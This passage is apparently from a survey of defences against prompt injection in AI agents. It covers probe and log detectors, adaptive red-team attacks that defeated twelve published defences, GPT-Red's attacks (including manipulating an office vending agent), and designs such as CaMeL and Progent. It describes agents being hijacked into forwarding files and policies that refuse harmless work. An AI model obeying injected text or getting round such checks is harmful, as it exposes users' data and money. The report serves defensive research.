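Fomin held out entire datasets and found that probes can also learn to recognise the dataset a text came from. Another classifier, trained to identify each prompt's source from the model's activations, was right 89% of the time. Removing the information that most clearly identified the sources made attack detection on new datasets slightly worse, which suggests that information about sources overlaps with information about attacks. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap in detection between familiar and new datasets. Results also varied between models. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in one unfamiliar dataset, while a probe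 on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

Dong and colleagues found that larger training sets narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. But their main tests all used AgentDojo, and a company's mailbox may differ from AgentDojo's tasks more than those tasks differ from each other.

A company also needs access to a model's activations to use these methods. Developers have that access to their own models, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's evaluation of an attention tracker on Gemini. Customers who use a closed model over the internet usually don't have it, but they could run a small open model alongside the closed one and read the small model's activations instead. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a probe on Qwen3-8B detected injections in records of other models' work about as well as those models' own probes did. This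 can show that an injection is present, but not necessarily that it took control of the large model, since the small model might resist an attack that the large one doesn't.

Few researchers have tested what happens when an attacker designs an injection to fool the probe, and their results conflict. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), such attacks caused Attention Tracker to miss 66% of injections on one benchmark and all of them on another. The detection rate of Wen and colleagues' probe fell from 100% to 48%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. In *PIShield*, by contrast, the detector still missed few injections, because changes that made an injection better at controlling the model also made it easier to detect. Dong and colleagues' probes detected nearly all attacks that another model had rewritten until they succeeded, but the rewriting wasn't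 designed to fool the probes.

The attackers who targeted these detectors had access to the model's internals, which an outsider emailing a company's closed assistant usually lacks. The outsider could practise on an open model, but nobody knows how well the attack would transfer. Combining detectors may help, because the attack that halved Wen and colleagues' detection rate barely changed the results of a separate text classifier. However, that classifier was much less accurate to begin with.

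### Detection from the record of actions

An operator who can't see inside a model can still examine what it did. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small detector on logs of agents' work, which record the tool used at each step, the agent's stated reasoning, the tool's inputs and the result. The detector also checks whether an action involves an address or website outside the user's known contacts and organisation.

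Each step the assistant takes gets one of four labels: benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. Suppose an assistant opens its inbox, reads an email containing an injection, forwards a file to the attacker and then writes the summary the user wanted. The correct labels, in order, are benign, injection point, hijacked and benign. If the assistant ignores the injection, the step where it reads the email is labeled a failed injection and the other steps are benign. An operator can use the labels to see whether an attack arrived, whether it succeeded, which source to distrust and which actions to undo.

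The test set contained 1,722 simulated runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine, based on tasks that were absent from training. DriftNet caught 763 of 775 successful attacks and, in 98.7% of them, found the exact step where the injection entered. It raised no alarm on the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an attack. A simpler detector, which counted features such as suspicious words and outside recipients, caught 90% of attacks that took over the rest of the run but only 11% of those in which the agent went back to its proper task after one or two bad steps. DriftNet caught 98.6% of this second kind.

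These figures probably overstate how well DriftNet would work in a real company. One language model generated all the runs, and each was only 3 to 11 steps long. The runs were also partly predictable from their fictional setting. A rule based only on the simulated users and companies distinguished successful attacks from other runs with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common answer. This can't explain how DriftNet found the right step within a run, but it may have inflated the overall detection rate. Pinjari and Saint-Germain did not test attackers who knew about the detector.

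DriftNet also flagged 14 of the 947 runs without a successful attack, or about 1.5%. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, only about one alarm in 16 would be real at these rates. Some legitimate tasks look suspicious in a log, such as sending an invoice to a supplier's new accountant. In 11 of the 12 attacks DriftNet missed, the agent's harmful actions stayed inside the organisation, for example moving an email or freezing a card. An attack through memory would be even harder to detect, because the injection would be in one log and the harmful action in another, perhaps weeks later.

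Logs are also read after the fact. An operator could run DriftNet after every step instead of at the end, but it could still detect a successful attack only after a hijacked action. The bank may be able to reverse a payment, but if the action was an email containing the sales figures, the attacker already has them.

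## Red-team tests and models trained to resist

Researchers tested most of the detectors above on attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can see what fails, change the wording and try again. A developer can find out what such an attacker could do by using a red team, a group of people or a program that attacks a system so that its makers can fix the weaknesses. Some developers now also train their models against an automated red team.

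### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, some designed for jailbreaks and others for prompt injections. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

The researchers had four families of attack to choose from. In each, the attacker proposes some texts, scores the results, keeps the best and revises them. In gradient attacks, a program uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which tokens to change, which requires full access to the model. The researchers consider these attacks unreliable because a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights so that it writes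 better ones. In search attacks, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising texts, but its weights stay the same. The fourth family is attacks by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition to beat the defences.

The simplest defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting, for example, uses special markers to set trusted text apart from outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded over 95% of the time, and people in the competition found 265 attacks that worked. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, did no better. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's request, so repeating the request didn't help.

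Training on examples of attacks was no more effective. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign was 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% with the search attack. An adaptive attacker could revise a text many times within one scenario, so the adaptive rates are closest to a success rate per scenario. Meta SecAlign's training also made unauthorised email replies more common.

Among the filters, Protect AI's detector let through over 90% of the search attacks, which could use the detector's own score as feedback. PIGuard did best, letting through 71%, but that may be partly because it flags text so readily. In Liu's test, it flagged nearly 30% of AgentDojo's clean outputs. Many of the successful texts contained no obvious attempt to override the user, and one read like an ordinary workplace policy. A filter could catch such texts only by also flagging more clean ones.

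MELON relies on the attacker not knowing how it works. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an instruction in the tool output, because a summary doesn't require it. The search attack used no knowledge of MELON but succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the run with the user's request. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew the method and could instruct the model to ignore the injection when summarising.

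Most of the twelve defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. On a subset of scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the program succeeded in 69% and the people in 100%. A scenario counted towards the human figure if anyone in the competition beat it. This standard is demanding but reasonable for a product that anyone on the internet can attack.

The researchers gave the automated attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant usually can't see a filter's score or learn why an email failed. But the people in the competition also had limited information and feedback, and they still succeeded against every defence.

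### Why fixed test sets mislead

A fixed test measures a defence against attacks chosen in advance, often because they worked on older models. A real attacker can choose attacks after seeing the defence. Suppose a filter catches 990 of 1,000 known wordings of a request to forward a file. A test using those wordings gives an attack success rate of 1%. But an attacker who tries them all will find the ten that get through and use only those, so every later attempt will get past the filter.

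Developers also already know the published attacks when they build defences. The public collections are small, so a model trained on them can learn to resist their particular phrases and nothing else. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that stopped nearly all the attacks in public tests were often among the easiest to break with new ones.

Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two of the company's older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores. Anthropic has retired a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming for the same reason. These scores are not reassuring, because the same companies' models don't resist adaptive attacks as well.

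Researchers had the same experience with image classifiers. Training on a fixed collection of manipulated images didn't protect a classifier against new ones. Computing new attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout training helped, but only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI has since applied this approach to language models.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

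*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) specifies how OpenAI's instruction hierarchy settles conflicts. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and tool. The system role belongs to OpenAI, and the developer role to the company that builds the application.

The rule starts with every response the model could give. It goes through the roles in order, and at each one keeps only the remaining responses that satisfy that role's instructions. If none do, it ignores those instructions and moves on to the next role.

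Suppose the developer forbids sending files outside the company, the user asks for a summary, and an email tells the assistant to forward the sales figures to an outsider. The email conflicts with the developer's rule, so the assistant ignores it. If the user asks the assistant to send the figures to an outsider, the assistant ignores that request for the same reason. A model that reliably follows the hierarchy can therefore resist some jailbreaks as well as prompt injections.

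But the rule applies only when instructions conflict, and some injections don't create a conflict. If a supplier's email asks the assistant to describe the supplier as the cheapest on the market, the assistant can include that claim in a summary without breaking anyone's instructions, so the rule, taken literally, would let the supplier influence the summary. Guo and colleagues class tool outputs as untrusted, but their attack tasks mostly cover cases where the instructions clearly conflict.

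In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Guo and colleagues chose tasks that a short Python program can score, such as keeping a PIN secret or including the word "kiwi" in every response. If another language model did the scoring, the model in training might learn to fool the scorer instead of learning the task.

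A second language model, which has no safety guardrails, writes the attacks during training. For each task, it tries to write a lower-priority message that gets the current version of the model being trained to break its rule. It has a limited number of tries and receives the result of each. Its final message goes into the task, and the model being trained answers several times and learns from the scores. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder to resist because it develops them against a model that is improving.

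A model could score well on many of these tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and refusing it counts as a failure. When the researchers left those tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%. But a score for helpfulness on sensitive requests fell from 0.77 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at attack success rates would have picked the less useful model.

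Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, and had 127 paid workers attack it before and after training. For most combinations of model and task type, successful attackers shared a $510 bounty. The researchers also tested the trained model with an output monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each response for violations of the hierarchy.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the worker succeeded | Attempts that succeeded |
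|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The workers tried harder against the trained model but succeeded only about a third as often. This is better evidence than a fixed test would give, because the workers could revise their attacks as they went.

Results for injections in tool outputs were more mixed. Resistance rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed test, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test that also includes conflicts between other roles. The trained model also got slightly worse at ordinary chat, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

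The researchers then trained an attacker against the finished model. The attacker's success rate started low but kept climbing as it learned. The output monitor had added little protection against fixed attacks, but it slowed this attacker's progress.

### GPT-Red

In those experiments, only one side learned at a time. Guo and colleagues ended by asking what would happen if attacker and defender learned together. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) described an attacker model, GPT-Red, trained alongside a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. A defender earns one when it resists the attack and completes its original task, so it can't earn a reward by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red's old attacks stop working and it has to find new ones.

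Each practice scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest runs for improving finished models. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, OpenAI copied the set-up of a public prompt-injection competition and compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human red-teamers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the people in 13%. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people had done better than an automated search, so the ranking seems to have reversed in under a year. But OpenAI ran this comparison itself and doesn't report how many people took part or how many attempts each side made. A larger or more persistent group of people might have done better.

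GPT-Red also practised attacks on a simulation of an AI agent that manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used them on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. Practising on a close copy was enough, even though people who defend weak systems often argue that outsiders can't practise on the real target. However, OpenAI had given GPT-Red a description of the system and let it watch the simulated agent's tool calls.

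OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of the GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI calls direct injections, which come from the user. OpenAI added further results to the model's system card in August 2026, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Sol failed on 3.77% of these, about 75 times its failure rate on direct injections.

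The two sets contain different attacks, so the ratio isn't a precise measure. Still, indirect attacks are probably harder to resist. When a user contradicts the system prompt, the conflict is plain, and the model can side with the system prompt. An agent that reads a web page has to use some of the page's content and may have to follow some of its instructions.

An average can also hide a specific weakness. An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks, which are also direct injections and resemble the forged reasoning in Ye and colleagues' study of role confusion. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI gives the rate for Sol only as "below 10%", which could be anywhere from almost zero to 200 times Sol's overall failure rate.

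GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after more training of this kind, failed on 0.21% of the indirect attacks and 0.01% of the direct ones. These are large improvements, but the tests measure resistance to the kind of attacker used in the model's training. To partly address this in its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused most of them.

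Another OpenAI test shows how badly a model can do when strangers' text appears in an unexpected form. Agents had a browsing task but no internet connection, and they could find a simulated message board stored in the browser's files. Posts on the board encouraged them to reveal private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, despite failing on only 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, so its resistance to familiar injections didn't carry over. Astra looked at the board but never followed its instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out this failure, so the 52% rate is a poor guide to everyday use.

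### One attempt and two hundred attempts

Most of OpenAI's figures are averages over single attempts, so it is hard to predict from them how often at least one of many attempts will work.

Suppose two assistants each fail on 10% of attempts across ten scenarios. The first has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario. After 20 attempts per scenario, an attacker will have beaten it in about 88% of the scenarios. The second assistant always fails in one scenario and never fails in the other nine, so an attacker will beat it in only 10% of the scenarios, whether they make 20 attempts at each or 2,000.

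Real models fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. According to Superalign, the model in these tests was acting as an agent operating a computer through its graphical interface. In coding tests, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

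If every attempt on the computer-use agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be 0.822²⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. The attacker would almost certainly have beaten every scenario. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14 and 57.1% is 8 out of 14. So the attacker probably failed in three scenarios however often it tried.

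The table makes the same comparison for two other models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Opus 4.5's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used. The last column shows what would happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

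| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Actual success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

For an attacker who doesn't learn from failure, the actual rate must be between the single-attempt rate and the rate in the last column. With 200 attempts, that range can be so wide that the single-attempt rate is nearly useless. An attacker who does learn could exceed the rate in the last column, because later attempts would be better than the first.

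### How recent models perform

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both kinds of rate, with and without safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacks came from Shade, an automated red-teaming tool from Gray Swan, and the safeguards were probes that inspect tool outputs. In the browser tests, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, and the safeguard was auto mode, which also checks the agent's actions. The figures below are for the model with extended reasoning switched on.

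| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios beaten, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards | Scenarios beaten, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The coding and computer-use rates per attempt are almost the same, but the successes were distributed differently. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios. In computer use, all 15 or so successes came from one scenario, and none of the 2,600 attempts on the other 13 scenarios succeeded. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would have reason to worry despite the low overall rate of 0.54%.

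Opus 5 is much more resistant than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23 of the 40 coding scenarios and 81 of the 129 browser scenarios without safeguards. More capable models aren't always more resistant, however. Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model, did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding, but attacks on it succeeded in 71 browser scenarios without safeguards, compared with nine for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

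Results from different system cards are hard to compare. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack in February, yet attacks succeeded in some coding scenarios against the newer Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the July card. The newer models may be more vulnerable, but a stronger attacker or harder scenarios would explain the change equally well. Small differences within a card can also be due to chance. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in eight coding scenarios without probes and 11 with them, although the probes are very unlikely to have helped the attacker.

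Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive. Shade could practise on the test scenarios themselves, whereas real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up and risk detection if they keep trying. The rates therefore probably overstate the danger from an ordinary attacker, but they could understate the danger from someone with a better attack than Shade's.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark can be used to compare companies' models. It grew out of a public competition and involved the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Participants looked for injections that would make an agent leak or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money. The version Anthropic used has 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

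Within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time on Opus 5, 5.5% on Opus 4.8 and 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Muse Spark had the lowest rate among models from outside Anthropic, at 16.5%. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. The rates were higher for OpenAI's cheaper models, at 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Companies often use cheap models for routine jobs that involve a lot of strangers' text, such as sorting mail. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

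OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a larger version of the benchmark, with 1,810 attacks. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Sol's rate was only 20.0% in Anthropic's test, so the larger version is probably harder, and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. If the extra attacks raised every model's rate in the same proportion, Astra's rate on the smaller version would be about 6%, still higher than Opus 5's, but that assumption is crude.

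Astra also did worse against Gray Swan's attacks than against GPT-Red's. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, so individual attempts must have succeeded at least 0.57% of the time on average (8.5 ÷ 15), nearly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's own test. Gray Swan had selected its attacks for their success, which may explain the gap. A buyer should still give more weight to the outside test, because Astra hadn't trained against Gray Swan.

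Not every developer publishes figures like these. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests on four surfaces and OpenAI on only one, for which it gave a single score for known attacks. Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has reported much more since then.

### Text that the user pastes

Anthropic also trains its models on injections placed in simulated web content, rewarding them for recognising and refusing the injected instructions. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. The card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the problem concerns text that users paste in themselves.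 Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text among the things the new model handles differently.

This is the route that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, in which a stranger's words arrive under the user's role. A model that has learned to distrust tool outputs can't tell from the role tag that this text came from someone else, and training it to obey users more faithfully could make it more likely to follow instructions in that text. It is unclear whether this happened to Opus 5.5. But a company that moved to the new model because of its better scores on web pages and tools could have become more exposed if its staff often paste in emails or documents. The application could reduce the risk by offering a separate way to attach outside text, so that it reaches the model with a different tag.

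### Auto mode

Auto mode is the strongest safeguard Anthropic offers against prompt injection. Its probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat each layer independently because the two layers check different things.

If the layers were independent, their miss rates would multiply, so if the probes missed 10% of attacks and the classifier missed 10%, together they would miss 1%. But an injection that reads like ordinary business and leads to an ordinary action, such as forwarding an invoice, could be hard for both layers to catch. For such attacks, the combined miss rate could be close to 10%.

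In the browser tests of Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. This is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. The tests ran in Claude Cowork, a different product from the coding agent Claude Code.

A commissioned test of auto mode in Claude Code also found an attack success rate of 0.00%. In August 2026, however, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection with no harmful instruction to detect had succeeded against auto mode running Opus 5 in 60 to 80% of attempts, on a small sample. Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) lists his report.

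The sample is too small to give an exact rate, but chance can't explain a result so far from zero. If an attack worked once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of two or more successes in ten tries would be about one in 22,000. The two results are compatible, because every attack in a test can fail while an attack outside the test works most of the time. Rehberger's result matters more to a developer deciding whether to leave Claude Code running unattended, because an attacker who finds an injection that works can keep using it until Anthropic blocks it.

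## Designs that limit the damage without detecting the attack

Rehberger's injection got past auto mode because it contained no harmful instruction to detect. A designer can prepare for such failures by assuming some injections will succeed and limiting what the assistant can do afterwards. If the assistant can email files only to the company's staff, a stranger who takes control of it still can't make it send him the sales figures, however he words his email.

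OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adopts this aim. OpenAI had found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled the tricks con artists play on people. In 2025, researchers outside OpenAI reported one such attack, an email about a company restructuring that mixed plausible chores with a claim that the reader's assistant was authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to an external site. It worked on ChatGPT in half the tests.

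OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to him, and he will believe some of them, so the company's software caps the amount he can pay out. The cap limits the loss even when nobody spots the lie.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to decide where to put such limits. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as a web page it reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so a defender can restrict the sink without blocking the source.

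Opening a link is a sink, because a web address can carry private data to the site's owner. ChatGPT has a check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that the agent is about to send to a third party. If it finds any, ChatGPT either shows it to the user and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the check for links that the agent opens by itself. A separate program crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to anyone's conversations. If a link's exact address is in that record, the agent can open it automatically. An address with a customer's phone number added to the end almost certainly won't be there, so the agent has to go elsewhere or the user sees a warning. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites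 wouldn't be enough, partly because many legitimate sites can redirect visitors to other sites.

The check also interrupts some harmless requests. OpenAI gives the example of a useful link to a car search that already includes the user's location, London, and so tells the car site where the user lives. The check doesn't stop every leak either, since an attacker can learn a little from which of several public addresses the agent opens. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, suggests preventing repeat visits to the same address, which would slow such a leak without ending it. The post also warns that some of OpenAI's own developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of their products.

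### Dangerous combinations

A developer can also limit the damage by choosing which capabilities to combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. An attacker can use the content to make the agent fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison has collected dozens of such flaws in commercial products, and the makers usually fixed them by blocking the way the data could be sent out. But a user who connects tools from several makers can recreate the combination, and no single maker can then prevent it.

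Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea beyond data theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can communicate externally or change things, such as by deleting a file or paying a bill. The table applies the rule to an email assistant.

| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the user loses |
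|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads email only from trusted senders | Help with email from strangers |
| Sensitive access | It runs in a test environment without real data | Help with the real mailbox |
| Free action | It emails only trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent. The agent can also change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could research a question on the open web and then open internal files, but only after the software has permanently cut off its outside communication.

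The rule is easy to apply, but it treats everything in a session alike. An assistant that handles a supplier's email needs all three properties, so a person would have to supervise it even when it only replies to an address the company has used for years. A system that records where each piece of information came from can allow that reply and still stop a suspicious one.

### CaMeL, step by step

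CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. Suppose an employee tells his assistant, "Send Bob the document he asked for in his email." Unlike an ordinary assistant, CaMeL makes its plan before any model has read the email.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which builds on his own earlier proposal to use two models. For Bob's document, it would work roughly as follows:

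1. A "privileged" model receives the employee's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the language Python. The program gets Bob's email, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts to run the program and fetches the email.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the name and the address. It has no tools, and the program can require its answer to have a particular form, such as an email address.
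4. The interpreter stores both answers and tags them. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the system, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. The privileged model doesn't see the answers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tags. It might send the document only if the recipient is trusted and is allowed to read it. Otherwise, it refuses or asks the employee.

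Suppose an attacker has planted text in the email that tells AI assistants to delete the mailbox and to use a new address for Bob. Even if this text completely fools the quarantined model, the model can't delete anything, because it has no tools and the program contains no step for deleting email. But it can return the attacker's address as Bob's. In Willison's original design, the document would then have gone to the attacker, a flaw that the DeepMind researchers pointed out. CaMeL's interpreter keeps a record that the address came from the email, and it stops or asks the user because the address isn't on the list of trusted recipients.

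The planted text could also change the document's name. If it named the payroll file and left Bob's address unchanged, Bob would receive the payroll file unless the tags showed that he wasn't allowed to read it. CaMeL fixes the steps before the outsider's text arrives, just as a parameterised database query fixes the command before the user's input is added. But with an agent, a wrong address or file name can be enough to cause harm, so CaMeL also needs the tags and policies.

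### FIDES and Progent

CaMeL's planner sees no results, which makes some tasks hard. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner can see trusted results as it works. FIDES labels each piece of data by whether an outsider could have tampered with it and by who may read it. It hides untrusted text behind a variable name and leaves the rest visible. The planner can read the hidden text, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers.

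*Progent* (2025) describes a simpler system that checks tool calls against a list of rules. For a request to pay the rent, the rules might allow payments only to the landlord's account. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, and ordinary software enforces them. Developers can add Progent to an existing agent without changing it, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require them to rebuild the agent. But Progent doesn't track where a value came from, so a rule that allowed emails to any address would also allow emails to the attacker's address.

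Progent's model can also revise the rules during a task, after reading a tool's output. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in that output could cause the model to loosen the rules. Progent would then correctly enforce the loosened rules.

### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues counted zero successful attacks against FIDES in AgentDojo, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after checking them by hand. They discounted some attacks in their tests because the policy allowed the action, such as posting a Slack message that contained no link and leaked nothing. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, although an attacker might still want to post messages in someone else's name.

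The policy also blocked much of the agent's work. Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks without the policy checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the same checks, because hiding untrusted text kept its context trusted for longer. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

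CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss. According to their figures, cited by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

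*AutoDojo* got less favourable results with five other models on three of the four environments. It also used adaptive attacks, in which a language model revised each injection over six rounds, given only the success rates of the previous versions. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. It also shows the attack success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attack or the adaptive one, whichever is higher, because a real attacker could use either.

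| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Progent | CaMeL | Attack success: no defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

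CaMeL gave the best protection overall, and adaptive attacks raised the success rate against it by at most a fraction of a percentage point over the fixed attack. Against PIGuard, a filter, the same attacker raised its success rate on GPT-4o-mini from zero to 28%. Rewording an injection can fool a filter, but CaMeL relies on where data such as an address came from, which rewording doesn't change.

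Whether CaMeL is worth using depends on the model. On GPT-4o-mini, it prevented attacks that otherwise worked more than half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted 98% of the attacks, so adding CaMeL cut the attack success rate by only about one percentage point, while task completion fell by 30 points. A company might still want CaMeL with a resistant model, because a better attacker could get past the model's training. Progent looks like the better choice on these figures, since it lowered task completion by at most 11 points.

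Progent's protection came with a large loss of completed tasks on AgentDyn, where the agent has to follow helpful instructions that it finds during a task. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 46.7% to 6.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 36.7% to 1.7%. Li and colleagues had already found that agents with CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks. *AutoDojo* explains that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each environment, so that result may partly reflect how much work CaMeL takes to set up.

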